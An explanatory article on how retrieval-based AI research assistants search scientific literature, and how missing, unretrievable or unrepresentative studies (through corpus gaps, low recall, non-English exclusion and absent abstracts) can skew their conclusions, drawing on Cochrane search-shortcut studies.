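# How gaps and bias in the scientific literature an AI system searches can skew its conclusions

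## How an AI system answers a question from scientific papers

Many AI systems answer scientific questions by searching a collection of papers, called a corpus, and writing from the passages they find. This method, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives readers citations to check and lets a language model use papers published after its training. But a study that is missing from the corpus, or that the search fails to find, has almost no chance of affecting the answer. If the missing studies have different results from the ones found, the conclusion will be skewed, and readers may not be able to tell from the text.

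The World Bank's *The evidence AI leaves behind* (2026) opens with the example of whether cash transfers keep girls in school. Cash transfers are payments that governments or charities make to poor households, sometimes on condition that the children attend class. The bank's ImpactAI tool answers questions about development programmes from more than 15,000 randomized controlled trials, experiments in which chance decides who receives a programme.

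Long before language models, researchers answered such questions with systematic reviews, which try to find and appraise every study on a question using a method fixed in advance. A good review takes a team a year or more. Many end in a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several studies into one estimate, usually giving large trials more weight than small ones. Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026) explain in *Domain-specific Information Retrieval* that medical reviewers must also publish the search queries they used, and warn that a missed document could lead to the wrong conclusion about a treatment.

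Two measures of a search's performance are recall, the share of a stated set of relevant studies that it finds, and precision, the share of its results that are relevant. Suppose forty trials have measured the effect of cash transfers on girls' schooling, and a search returns fifty papers, including thirty of the forty. Recall is then 30/40, or 75%, and precision is 30/50, or 60%. A recall figure is hard to interpret without knowing which set was used. Nobody has a complete list of the trials on a question, so evaluators usually use the studies included in an existing systematic review. Someone who wants a quick explanation from a chatbot mostly needs precision, because a few good papers are enough, but recall matters more to a ministry deciding whether to pay for a programme.

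### The steps between question and answer

Before anyone asks a question, the provider builds an index. It collects a record for each paper, containing the title, the abstract and, where access allows, the full text. A keyword index lists the records that contain each word. An embedding index stores each text as a list of numbers, which a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Providers differ in what they embed. ImpactAI makes an embedding for each trial result, so a trial that measured both school attendance and child nutrition can turn up in searches for either. Scopus AI, an assistant from the publisher Elsevier, matches questions against abstracts, according to *Scopus AI-Enabled Features (Scopus AI, Semantic Search, AI Query Builder)*. That kind of search can't match a question to a schooling result that is missing from the abstract.

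Next, the system turns the question into a query. In *AI Search capabilities in Scopus are expanding* (2026), librarian Aaron Tay distinguishes three operations that vendors all call "AI search". A language model may interpret the question and infer filters from it, such as a range of years. It may rewrite the question as a Boolean query for a keyword engine. Or the system may convert the question into an embedding and look for the texts with the nearest embeddings. A system can combine several of these operations, and an error in the first carries into the others. For example, a well-built Boolean query based on a misread question returns irrelevant results.

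For the cash-transfer question, a Boolean query would join synonyms with OR and concepts with AND. It might be ("cash transfer" OR "unconditional grant" OR "social assistance payment") AND ("girls" OR "female students") AND ("enrolment" OR "attendance" OR "dropout"). The search would miss a trial whose abstract describes "stipends" for "adolescent women", because those terms match neither of the first two groups.

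Embedding search is more likely to find that trial. The system compares the list of numbers, or vector, that represents the question with the one that represents each document, commonly by computing a cosine. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. "Stipends for adolescent women" should be close to "cash transfers for girls", but so will some texts that only sound similar. The World Bank gives the example of a study of tablet computers in classrooms, which is close to a question about AI tutors.

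Embedding search also has no natural end. Keenious, an academic search provider, explains to its users that similarity falls gradually down the list of results, whereas a record in a keyword database either matches or doesn't. Someone therefore has to choose a cut-off, usually by keeping the k most similar texts, the "top k". A larger k finds more of the relevant studies but also brings in more irrelevant ones. *MetaSyn* (2026), a test built from published meta-analyses, compared three search methods on 86 cases with k set at 100. A standard keyword method reached 64.6% recall, a general embedding model 77.8%, and a model trained for the task 84.2%.

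Many systems then rerank their results, using a fast search to gather a large pool of papers and a slower, more careful one to reorder it. According to Tay's *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, Consensus, a commercial assistant for academic literature, combined keyword and embedding search, kept about 1,500 results, and reordered them by relevance and by signs of "research strength": citation counts, recency and the reputation of the journal. It then used the top 20 to answer the question. In a longer search that Tay ran, 20 queries returned 1,004 hits, and following citation links added 43, for a total of 1,047. The system dropped 333 because they were duplicates or had no abstract, and another 141 for low relevance. It used 50 of the remaining 573. The user could see all these counts but not the rule that determined which papers made the top 50.

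Finally, the system passes the question and the remaining texts to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. Scopus AI's first summary may cite up to 20 papers. On cash transfers, the answer might be three paragraphs reporting higher enrolment, with a dozen references. Whether those dozen are typical of all the trials depends on what happened before the model began writing.

### Repeated searches and trained-in knowledge

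A deep-research tool repeats these steps many times. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a common design in which the agent plans sub-questions, retrieves and reads sources, updates its working state, and repeats the cycle until it can write a report. For a question about cash transfers, the plan might separate conditional from unconditional payments, and enrolment from exam results. If the agent reads in the first papers that effects differ by age, it can search next for results from secondary schools. Google's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* describes the same cycle for its product and gives a maximum run time of 120 minutes.

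Repeated searching helps with vocabulary, since a paper found in the second round may supply the word "stipend" for the third, but it cannot reach a study outside the corpus. The agent also has to decide when to stop without a list of relevant studies to check against. The research agent in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), for instance, is instructed to search until it has "a comprehensive and multi-perspective set of evidence", which leaves the model to decide whether the evidence is complete. Undermind, another academic search company, has modelled the problem and estimated that a search has found 80–98% of the relevant papers after evaluating about 150 to 300 papers. Tay, who reports the estimate, treats it as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

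The same experimental agent must answer only from the documents it retrieves, without using prior knowledge. This instruction governs what the model should write, but what it learned in training can still affect which searches it runs. In *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me* (2026), Tay describes asking an assistant for datasets on audit reports. The model searched by name for one dataset, Audit Analytics. It had learned of the dataset in training and used the search to confirm that the library held it.

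This is convenient for finding a dataset, but it may tilt a search for evidence toward what is already famous. If a model's training text mentions Mexico's Progresa programme, one of the best-known cash-transfer schemes, thousands of times, the model may well search for it by name and run no separate query for a small trial in a district that few people have written about. This is an inference from Tay's example, which involves the same mechanism, and not a measured effect.

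A model can also produce references without searching. Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*, discuss an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard to reproduce the reference lists of systematic reviews on shoulder injuries. Adamidi and colleagues do not count this as retrieval, because the chatbots queried no database and the scores measured how far the models' memory overlapped with a real list.

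### What the systems of late 2026 search

The steps are much alike from product to product, but the corpora are not.

Academic assistants search an index of scholarly records. Elicit counts over 138 million papers from three databases, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed. Consensus draws on the same three and searches more than 400 million, according to *Consensus*, Anthropic's listing for connecting the tool to its model, Claude. The difference is poor evidence of how many cash-transfer trials each tool's index holds, because totals depend on how a provider treats duplicate and incomplete records. OpenAlex alone lists 243 million publications, but Elicit removes overlapping and incomplete records before it counts.

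The gaps in an index matter more than its size. Elicit excludes books, dissertations and non-academic publications, so it would probably miss an evaluation that a ministry issued only as a report. It uses only the title and abstract of a paywalled paper unless the user has a subscription and installs a browser extension. Scopus AI searches documents published since 2003, so it cannot find a trial from 2001. AI search features are also becoming the standard way to search older databases. Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, planned to make its AI-assisted Smart Search the default page for all users during 2026.

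General deep-research tools search the open web. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* lists the public web and the user's uploaded files as the default sources, with connected apps as an option. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* lists Google Search as the default and says users can add their own mail and documents. These tools can find the ministry's report, a working paper on an economist's home page, or a press release about either one, but they may get only the abstract of a paywalled article.

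A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, can search for and download papers through software it writes or operates, and a researcher can give it a library login. According to Anthropic's *Literature access*, Claude looks for a paper's text in free copies first, then through publishers for which the user holds a key, then through the library's proxy server, and finally on the publisher's own page. A key does not give access to papers the user has no right to read. Even when the user has that right, a publisher may block automated downloads. In *I Used Claude Code to Build a Local Archive of Every Paper*, an academic on the blog practicespace found that the engineering publisher IEEE did so even through a university proxy. Downloading over the campus network worked until the site began returning errors after about fifteen files.

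Other assistants, such as Google's NotebookLM, answer only from files that the user supplies. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, when many sources are loaded, NotebookLM first retrieves the most relevant material and then builds a response from it, and it gives no response if the sources lack the answer. Someone who uploads twelve papers on cash transfers gets an answer based only on those twelve, and any slant in how they were chosen carries over. Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook* adds that the tool cannot import paywalled web pages, which makes free papers easier to include.

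These products are becoming less distinct. Companies now offer connectors that let a general assistant query a scholarly index directly. Tay's *The agentic researcher* describes agents that combine a personal reference library with live university repositories, and Tay's *From Fixed Search Workflows to Agentic Academic Search* describes a connector from the publisher Wiley that returns passages of full text. An answer from such an agent may draw on several corpora, each with its own omissions.

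### The chain from research to answer

Research passes through five stages before an AI system writes a sentence about it, and studies can drop out between each stage and the next.

| Link | For the cash-transfer question | Why a study may go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Studies carried out | Every trial that tested transfers and measured girls' schooling | The researchers never write it up, or journals turn it down |
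| Studies published | Trials with a public article, working paper or report | The corpus excludes its type, language or year, or lacks readable text |
| Studies in the corpus | Trials that the system can search and read | The query misses its wording, or it ranks below the cut-off |
| Studies retrieved | Trials whose text reaches the model | The text lacks the needed figures, or the model passes over it |
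| Studies used in the answer | Trials on which the conclusion rests | |

An automated meta-analysis shows several of these losses. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) tested a system of AI agents against a meta-analysis of seven studies by human researchers. The system recovered five of the seven, a recall of 71.4%. Its search missed one of the remaining two and found the other, but the system could not obtain the full text automatically. It also discarded papers that reported too few numbers for a calculation. Its final synthesis used eight studies, including three that the human team had not included. At least one of those three came out after the human team had finished searching, so the human list was also incomplete by then.

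The effect of missing studies on an AI system's answer depends on which studies are missing. If damaged files remove one cash-transfer trial in ten, regardless of the results, the answer rests on less evidence and should be less certain, but it isn't biased in either direction. If journals reject trials in which the payments made no difference, the remaining trials make the payments look more effective than they are. Gaps unrelated to the results can also skew the answer. A corpus with few papers in Spanish would miss many Latin American evaluations, whatever they found, and the answer would be skewed if transfers work better or worse there than elsewhere.

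A corpus can have high coverage without being representative. Coverage is the share of all relevant studies that the corpus holds in a form the system can search and read. Representativeness is how closely those studies resemble all the relevant ones in their results, places, populations and methods. A corpus with an effectively random half of the trials can support a more accurate estimate than one with 90% of them that leaves out those in which the treatment failed.

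Losses also accumulate across the steps, and a good search cannot recover studies lost before it. If each of the four steps kept 80% of the studies that reached it, the answer would rest on about 41% of the research. Published recall figures rarely cover all four steps. In a World Bank test, ImpactAI's search by meaning found 85% of the known trials, but the Bank counted only trials that systematic reviewers had included and that its own database already held. The figure therefore describes only the step from corpus to retrieval, and an unpublished cash-transfer trial could not have lowered it.

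## When missing studies change a conclusion

Whether missing studies change a system's conclusion depends on how their results differ from those it has. A system can still answer a question correctly without most of the studies on it, but missing just two can also lead it to the wrong answer. A short formula gives the size of the error, and researchers have measured how often such errors matter by removing studies from human systematic reviews and redoing the analysis.

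### Coverage, representativeness and quality

Representativeness can't be measured with a single percentage, as coverage can, because the trials in a corpus can match the full set of trials in their results but differ in their countries or methods. It also depends on the question. A corpus of mostly Mexican and Brazilian trials might represent the research on Latin America well but the research on West Africa badly.

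Quality is a property of each individual study. A study is high quality if its design and conduct make its result a fair measure of the effect. Reviewers usually judge this by looking for risks of bias. For example, they check whether the staff enrolling participants could tell who would get the treatment, or whether the people measuring the outcome knew who had received it.

A corpus that holds nearly all the trials on a question can be less representative than a small random sample of them. Even a complete corpus can mislead if the studies in it are poor. Suppose it held every trial of cash transfers and girls' schooling, but all of them measured attendance by asking parents, who were paid only if their daughters attended. Parents would have a reason to overstate attendance, all the trials would share the error, and better searching could not remove it.

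### The error in an average

Take a set of equally weighted studies, and let c be the share of them that the answer includes. The mean of the full set combines two other means:

full mean = c × included mean + (1 − c) × missing mean

Subtracting this from the included mean gives the error:

included mean − full mean = (1 − c) × (included mean − missing mean)

The error in the average result equals the share of studies that are missing multiplied by the difference between the average results of the included and missing studies. Missing studies therefore cause no error if those two averages are the same.

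Suppose 20 equally large trials have tested a cash transfer. In ten places it raised attendance by 0.40 on some common scale, and in the other ten it did nothing, so the true average is 0.20. A corpus with a random eight of these trials will contain, on average, four successes and four failures, which gives 0.20, but any particular eight may give a higher or lower figure. The typical error is about 0.056, which is the standard deviation of the 20 effects (0.20) divided by the square root of eight, then multiplied by √(12/19) to adjust for drawing from only 20 trials. About one draw in six is off by 0.10 or more.

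Now suppose a corpus holds ten of the trials, nine successes and one failure. It contains more of the research than the random eight, but its average is 0.36. The ten missing trials average 0.04, so the formula gives an error of 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.04) = 0.16. Nothing in the ten trials would alert an analyst to this error, since nine of them agree. The usual calculation treats them as a random sample and gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.45, which excludes the true average.

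More studies would not fix this. If there were 2,000 trials in the same proportions, a random 800 would have a typical error of about 0.0055, a tenth of the earlier figure. A selective 1,000 with the same nine-to-one mix would still average 0.36, and the confidence interval around that wrong number would be much narrower.

However, mild selection can do less harm than a small sample. If only two of the original 20 trials are missing and both are failures, the average of the rest is 0.22, which is typically closer to the truth than the average of a random eight. With 2,000 trials and 200 missing failures, the average is again 0.22, but the average of a random 800 would be closer.

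Studies seldom count equally in a meta-analysis. The formula still holds if c is the share of the total weight, provided the weights stay fixed, so losing even a few studies can remove much of the evidence. *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches led to identical or very similar effect estimates* (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2020) describes a meta-analysis of five trials in which two carried 82.5% of the weight. Both were unpublished trials from the treatment's industry sponsor, and none of the shortened searches could find them. The review measured withdrawals because of side effects with an odds ratio, which is the odds of withdrawing with the treatment divided by the odds without it. Without the missing trials, the odds ratio changed by a factor of up to 2.39.

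### Fragile and robust questions

The average result of the included studies cannot differ from that of the missing ones by more than the range of all the results. If every trial found an effect between 0.15 and 0.25, losing half of them could move the average by at most 0.05. If the results run from 0.00 to 0.40, losing half could move it by up to 0.20. A conclusion is therefore more robust to missing studies when many studies agree.

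Missing studies are also more likely to change a conclusion when a question has few studies, because each one is a large part of the total. Many medical questions have few studies. Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, reanalysed 2,512 meta-analyses. The median meta-analysis had four studies, and the median study had 101 participants.

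Whether missing studies change a conclusion also depends on the question. In the 20-trial example, the selective set of ten trials correctly shows that transfers help on average, but it gives the wrong answer to a ministry that will pay for the programme only if the effect is above 0.25.

Missing studies are especially likely to hide rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 2,000, all its trials together may contain only two cases, and both may be in the same trial. A review that misses that trial will find no cases. Marshall and colleagues warn that smaller or harder-to-find studies may matter more for adverse effects than for benefits. They also single out reviews that test whether two treatments are equivalent. The conclusions of those reviews depend on the width of the confidence interval, which missing studies can change even when the average effect barely moves.

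An AI system asked whether anyone has ever shown something can answer yes once it finds one sound study, and can ignore the rest of the literature. If it finds none and answers no, it is wrong if it missed even one such study.

### Human reviews with fewer databases

Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews in health care, publishes the studies and data behind each review, so researchers can remove the studies that a narrower search would have missed and see whether the conclusion changes.

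Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018), in *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, chose 60 Cochrane reviews at random and repeated their searches in 14 shortened forms. These used one, two or all three of the databases MEDLINE, Embase and CENTRAL (Cochrane's own register of trials), with or without a check of reference lists. When a search missed studies, the team recalculated the results and asked Cochrane authors whether the conclusion would change. With Embase alone, conclusions changed in 27% of reviews (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), counting any loss of certainty as a change. With all three databases and reference lists, 8% changed. Conclusions reversed less often, in about 2% of reviews when the search combined two databases, or one database with reference lists.

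The 2020 analysis by Ewald and colleagues examined the estimates from 47 of the same reviews. Depending on the search, 34% to 79% of the estimates stayed identical, while 6% to 13% switched direction or became impossible to calculate. None of the estimates that switched direction was statistically significant, so weak signs of benefit became weak signs of harm, or the reverse. The shortened searches did not consistently make effects larger or smaller, and standard errors grew by only 2% to 6% on average. The formula predicts this pattern when studies go missing for reasons largely unrelated to their results.

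It also helped that some of the searches missed mainly small trials. The trials that a MEDLINE search missed had a median of 100 participants, compared with 135 for the trials it found. In more than half of the meta-analyses, even the weakest search kept at least 86% of the trials and 96% of the participants.

Halladay, Trikalinos and colleagues (2015), in *Using data sources beyond PubMed has a modest impact on the results*, tested whether the results of 50 Cochrane reviews would change if they included only studies indexed in PubMed, a free database that includes MEDLINE. Statistical significance changed in one review. But the team chose only meta-analyses with at least ten studies, which excludes the smaller ones, where a missing study can most easily change the result. They also assumed that a search would find every relevant study in the database.

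That assumption is too generous. Ewald, Klerings and colleagues (2022), in *Searching two or more databases decreased the risk of missing relevant studies*, measured coverage and recall separately in the same 60 reviews. MEDLINE, Embase and CENTRAL together held 96% of the 2,080 publications the reviews included, but the reviewers' own queries found only 83%. For treatments other than drugs, the databases held 94% and the queries found 74%, probably because a drug has a few fixed names, whereas a psychological programme can go by many.

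The team then compared these figures with what had happened to each conclusion. The ranges below cover seven combinations of the three databases.

| Conclusion after the shortened search | Reviews, of 60 | Median coverage | Median recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same, with the same certainty | 44–54 | 88–100% | 78–93% |
| Same, with less certainty | 2–8 | 63–79% | 45–75% |
| Opposite | 1–3 | 63–97% | 52–79% |
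| No conclusion possible | 3–7 | 61–86% | 20–54% |

Low recall is a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular review's conclusion will change. One review of giving beta-blockers around the time of surgery included 89 publications. The three databases held 86 of them and the queries found 70, a recall of 79%, and the conclusion reversed. Two other reviews had a lower median recall, 68%, but kept their conclusions with less certainty. Ewald and colleagues point out that some missed publications may never have contributed to the calculated results, so missing them would not have changed those results.

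In individual meta-analyses, the share of trials a search misses can also be a poor guide to how much the estimate changes. *The contribution of databases to the results of systematic reviews* (Hartling, Featherstone and colleagues, 2016) lists examples. In one, a search of two databases found only one of five trials, yet the estimate moved by just 7%, from −21.3 to −22.9, although its confidence interval more than doubled in width. In another, the search found 19 of 24 trials and the estimate shrank by 45%, from −0.45 to −0.25, neither of which was statistically distinguishable from zero.

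The largest test is a simulation by Marshall and colleagues, which covered 2,512 meta-analyses containing 16,088 studies. They removed studies by simple rules and recalculated each odds ratio. In the meta-analyses not included in the table, the odds ratio changed by 5% to 20%.

| Studies kept | Share of all studies | Odds ratio changed by less than 5% | Changed by 20% or more | No result possible |
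|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed in PubMed | 89% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| Published in the last 20 years | 77% | 71% | 10% | 11% |
| At least 100 participants | 52% | 46% | 15% | 25% |
| Published in the last 10 years | 46% | 39% | 18% | 30% |
| Published in the last 5 years | 25% | 19% | 19% | 49% |

The damage grew steadily as more studies went missing, but reviewers could notice much of it, such as when a search found nothing, and could then search more widely. False alarms, where the result was statistically significant in the reduced set of studies but not in the full set, occurred in only 0.6% to 3.0% of meta-analyses.

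On average the results hardly changed, with mean changes ranging from 1.6% in favour of the treatment to 4.5% against it. This is more reassuring about medicine as a whole than about any one question, because errors for and against different treatments cancel out in the average but still mislead readers of the individual reviews.

Some of the changes may have been improvements. Among studies outside PubMed, 65% had a high or unclear risk of bias in how they randomized participants, compared with 49% of those in PubMed. Marshall and colleagues therefore suggest that a review that misses small, poorly run trials could come closer to the truth than the original review.

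### Leaving out other languages

Reviewers often exclude studies in languages other than English to save time and the cost of translation. Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues, in *Excluding non-English publications from evidence-syntheses did not change conclusions*, removed such studies from 59 Cochrane reviews. No conclusion changed, although in two cases the reviews' authors would have been less certain. But the restriction removed only 31 of 1,281 studies, and 43 of the reviews lost nothing. With no changes in 59 reviews, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. (The team's poster gives this limit as 0.6 in the text and 6% in the chart; the chart is right.)

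Later work in medicine mostly agrees. In *Restricting evidence syntheses of interventions to English-language publications is a viable methodological shortcut*, Dobrescu, Nussbaumer and colleagues (2021) reviewed the earlier studies and found that excluding non-English publications changed statistical significance in 23 of 259 meta-analyses, or 9%. The GRADE Working Group (2021), which develops methods for rating evidence, noted that the effect appeared greater in complementary and alternative medicine, perhaps because researchers publish more of that work in other languages.

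Hausner, Sturtz and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports*, examined 70 reports by Germany's agency for assessing health treatments. Leaving out non-English publications changed the conclusions of four reports (6%), affecting 13 outcomes. For 12 of these outcomes, no usable data remained. The result for the other, pain in patients who used a motorized device to move the shoulder after surgery, became falsely encouraging. The agency had drawn no conclusion about pain because two studies, one published in English and one in German, had conflicting results. Without the German study, the English one amounted to a "hint" of benefit.

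The agency had rated all ten non-English studies that changed a conclusion as highly biased, so it is unclear how much a reader would lose without them. Hausner and colleagues still recommend a wider search when a treatment is available mainly in one region. Their example is a different product, an active-motion device hardly marketed outside Germany.

There is less evidence outside medicine, and it is less reassuring. *Ignoring non-English-language studies may bias ecological meta-analyses* (Konno, Akasaka and colleagues, 2020) compared English-language and Japanese-language studies within four meta-analyses. Few meta-analyses were suitable because 36 of the 40 candidate articles had included only studies in English.

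One of the four was about how abandoning rice fields affects biodiversity. It drew on six studies in English and 25 in Japanese, all conducted in Japan. The average effect was positive in the English studies but negative across all 31. Almost all the research on plants, amphibians and fish was in Japanese, and once the team allowed for the type of species or landscape, the difference between the languages was no longer statistically significant. The English results apparently differed because those studies covered different wildlife, so a gap like this can reverse a conclusion even when nobody has suppressed an unwelcome result.

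The differences were smaller in the other three meta-analyses. English studies alone overstated the effect of light on leaf lifespan by 7%, and the main analysis found no significant difference between studies in different languages for two questions about thinning forests.

### Whether the findings apply to AI search

There are good reasons not to worry much about gaps. In medicine, ordinary shortcuts left most conclusions intact and pushed the results in no consistent direction. A faster answer may also be worth the losses. A systematic review takes an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication, and many clinical questions have no review. In a survey of 556 guideline developers and policy makers, which Marshall and colleagues cite, respondents would accept a median 10% risk of a wrong answer from a faster review. If a wrong answer means an opposite conclusion, a search of two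 databases meets that standard.

Some AI searches may do as well as two-database searches. ImpactAI found 88% of the known trials in its database when the World Bank combined search by meaning with search by catalogue terms. Two-database searches in the 60 Cochrane reviews had a median recall of 85% to 89%, although that figure also counts publications missing from the databases.

Other AI searches miss far more trials. Using catalogue terms alone, the World Bank's tool found 45% of the known trials. With that share of trials, Cochrane reviews often became less certain or could reach no conclusion. An assistant that passes only 20 papers to its language model may cope well with a question that has six trials, but if there are 60, it must leave out at least two-thirds of them.

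The human shortcuts also kept an advantage that AI tools may lack, because Nussbaumer-Streit and Ewald's group dropped databases but reused the original queries, most of which trained information specialists had written. A system like *AutoSynthesis* changes the query as well as the database, since its search agent is instructed to write short keyword phrases and to avoid Boolean operators unless they are essential.

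One test of human reviewers comes closer to what an AI system does. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* paired a much-reduced search with screening by one person on three topics. For the two cancer topics, the original reviewers would have drawn the same conclusions, sometimes with less certainty. For the third topic, unconditional cash transfers, the search missed 67% of the relevant studies, and two of the three rapid reviews no longer had enough evidence for a conclusion. On the cash-transfer topic and one of the cancer topics, the lone screeners added to the searches' losses by rejecting between 14% and 56% of the relevant studies that the searches had found.

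AI search may also lose studies less randomly. A trial's inclusion in Embase is only weakly related to whether the treatment worked, but citation counts, which some assistants use to rank papers, may be more closely related. If trials with striking results attract more citations, the top 20 papers will contain too many of them, and the error will have a consistent direction. This effect is a concern that has not been measured, but the simulation by Marshall and colleagues gives a rough idea of what happens when an answer rests on one prominent study. Keeping only the largest trial preserved the statistical significance of the full meta-analysis in 81% of cases, but changed the odds ratio by 30% or more in 34%.

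Statistical weighting protected the human reviews too. In a meta-analysis, missing a trial of 50 pupils hardly changes the result if the search has found one of 5,000 pupils. A language model that summarizes 20 abstracts applies no fixed weights, so a small trial may influence the summary as much as a large one. The summary therefore depends more on which small trials the model retrieves.

The databases may also cover less than the older tests suggest. *Searching two or more databases* found that MEDLINE and Embase together held 87% of the publications in its sample. *Supplementary databases increased literature search coverage beyond PubMed and Embase* examined Cochrane-style reviews published between 2017 and 2022 in four specialties. It found that PubMed and Embase covered an average of 71.5% of the publications, and that 5.8% were in none of the databases studied.

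These experiments all start from the studies that a thorough review found. In the 129 meta-analyses in *Grey literature in systematic reviews*, 96% of the review teams had looked for unpublished studies, but such studies made up only 15 of the 780 included. Removing those 15 would show little about the effect of trials that no reviewer found. If publication bias has kept failed trials out of the literature, a shortened search and a full one can reach nearly the same wrong result.

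## Papers a system cannot find or cannot read

An AI system may be unable to find or read a published paper. Its corpus may have no record of the paper, or only a record without an abstract. Even when the record is complete, the full text may be behind a paywall, on a website that blocks automated visitors, or in a scanned image that software cannot search. In a test with 102 known papers, logging in to a university library nearly doubled the number that one AI tool found and raised another tool's total more than fivefold.

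### Papers missing from the corpus

Many AI search tools draw on the same few open indexes, so one gap can affect them all. Webster (2026), in *Scholarly AI Search Shortcomings and the Need for Better Metadata*, lists OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, PubMed, arXiv and Crossref. Crossref registers permanent identifiers for papers and stores the descriptions that publishers send with them.

Borrego and Urbano (2025) report in *OpenAlex* that OpenAlex held 271.3 million records in November 2025. These include 1.7 million library guides, but many journal articles are missing. *Beyond openness* (2025) reports that OpenAlex had 1.55 million of the 6.45 million articles from one set of Chinese journals.

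Reports and books can be harder to find. OpenAlex keeps another 192 million records, partly from institutional repositories, in a separate expansion with lower-quality descriptions. If a ministry's evaluation of cash transfers is only in the expansion, a tool that loads the standard version will not have it. An agent might find the report through the reference list of a later paper, but OpenAlex has no references for 64% of its records, and some of its lists are incomplete. Borrego and Urbano describe an article that cited nine works, of which OpenAlex listed five. It left out a book and three items from the US Department of Education. For the same 16.8 million recent publications, Scopus and Web of Science each had about 725 million references, compared with 586 million in OpenAlex.

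Missing affiliation data can also hide a paper. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found 17,432 links between papers and German institutions that were in Scopus but not in OpenAlex. An OpenAlex search limited to one institution's work would miss the papers whose links to it are missing, though a search by topic might find some of them. Such gaps exist partly because Elsevier and Springer Nature do not share authors' affiliations through Crossref (*Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*).

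A provider can lose many more papers by choosing the wrong part of an index as its corpus. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) built collections of papers in four fields of AI research. For each field, they started with about 20 landmark papers, added every paper up to 2025 that cited one of them, and then added every paper that at least two of those citing papers cited. To check each collection, they had a language model pick out the references in expert surveys that belonged to the field.

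The collection on code generation, in which AI writes computer programs, contained 92.9% of 718 such references. A corpus the team built by filtering OpenAlex for the keyword "code generation" contained only 17.8%. Zhong and colleagues explain that much of the work a field builds on does not use the field's name, just as a trial of "stipends" may never mention cash transfers.

The audit probably overstates how well the citation method works. A survey of code generation is likely to cite a landmark paper, so the survey would supply one of the two citations that each of its references needed. A single keyword is also a cruder filter than most search tools use. Neither point changes the 17.8%, which shows how few of a field's papers may carry its label.

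Following citations can also miss new work. Coverage was lowest, at 79.0%, for research on automating science, where the surveys cited many papers from 2026. The collection misses a new preprint if nobody has cited it and no index has yet filed it under the topic.

### Records without a usable abstract

A record without an abstract gives a search tool little more than a title. Suppose a trial of cash transfers is titled "Money, mothers and time use in two districts" and reports its results on girls' schooling in the abstract. Without the abstract, a keyword search for "attendance" cannot match it, and its embedding will reflect money and time use more than schooling. Even if the search finds the record, the title won't give the language model the result.

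Some systems drop such records, as Consensus did in Tay's test. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) also left them out of its document comparison because its method could not represent a document without an abstract.

Estimates of the gap vary widely, mainly because researchers count different sets of papers. The table shows Borrego and Urbano's count, a comparison cited in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues* (Kim, Holst and Ginis, 2026), and figures for two fields from *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) and *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026).

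| Papers counted | Index | Share with an abstract | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All standard records, November 2025 | OpenAlex | 60% | Borrego and Urbano |
| 16.8 million papers | OpenAlex | 87% | Kim and colleagues |
| The same 16.8 million | Scopus and Web of Science | Over 92% | Kim and colleagues |
| 4,000 biomedical papers | PubMed | 99.4% | *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* |
| The same 4,000 | OpenAlex | 99.4% | *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* |
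| The same 4,000 | Semantic Scholar | 98.3% | *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* |
| The same 4,000 | Crossref | 75.4% | *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* |
| 1.8 million engineering articles, 2015–2025 | OpenAlex, with gaps filled from Semantic Scholar | 68.0% | *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* |

The 60% for all of OpenAlex overstates the problem, since many of its records describe editorials, tables of contents and other items that never had an abstract. The contrast between biomedicine and engineering is more informative. Elsevier had given Crossref no abstracts for its 360 papers in the biomedical sample. But OpenAlex lacked an abstract for only 23 of the sample's 4,000 papers, so it must have obtained most of Elsevier's from another source, possibly PubMed, which it draws on. In engineering, which PubMed mostly does not cover,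 only 35.9% of Elsevier's articles and 21.6% of Springer's had an abstract of at least 40 words.

Cash-transfer research is probably closer to engineering in this respect. Two of the main journals in development economics, *World Development* and the *Journal of Development Economics*, belong to Elsevier, and much of what they publish is not in PubMed.

OpenAlex has deliberately removed some abstracts from its index. In November 2022 it removed those of Springer Nature papers that were not open access, and in November 2024 it did the same for Elsevier. Kramer (2024) estimated in *More open abstracts?* that the second removal would take up to 11.5 million abstracts out of the index. Before that removal, OpenAlex had abstracts for 82% of Elsevier's recent journal articles. By September 2025, coverage of articles from 2022 to 2024 was as low as 22.5%, according to Library Learning Space (2025),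 which summarized a post by Tay.

Kramer links the removals to the growing commercial value of abstracts. Elsevier had launched an AI tool that relies on abstracts and had sold another developer the right to use the ones from its own journals. Webster agrees that publishers want to protect their revenue but thinks they also have legitimate concerns about attribution and AI companies that collect material with little control.

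Other publishers have instead made more abstracts available. The share of recent journal articles with an abstract in Crossref rose from 21% in September 2020 to 52% in October 2024. Crossref's *I4OA Hall of Fame 2023 edition* records that Wiley began depositing abstracts in August 2023. In the 2026 biomedical sample, 99.1% of Wiley's papers had one. An AI system may therefore miss more papers in some fields than in others, depending on which companies publish the journals.

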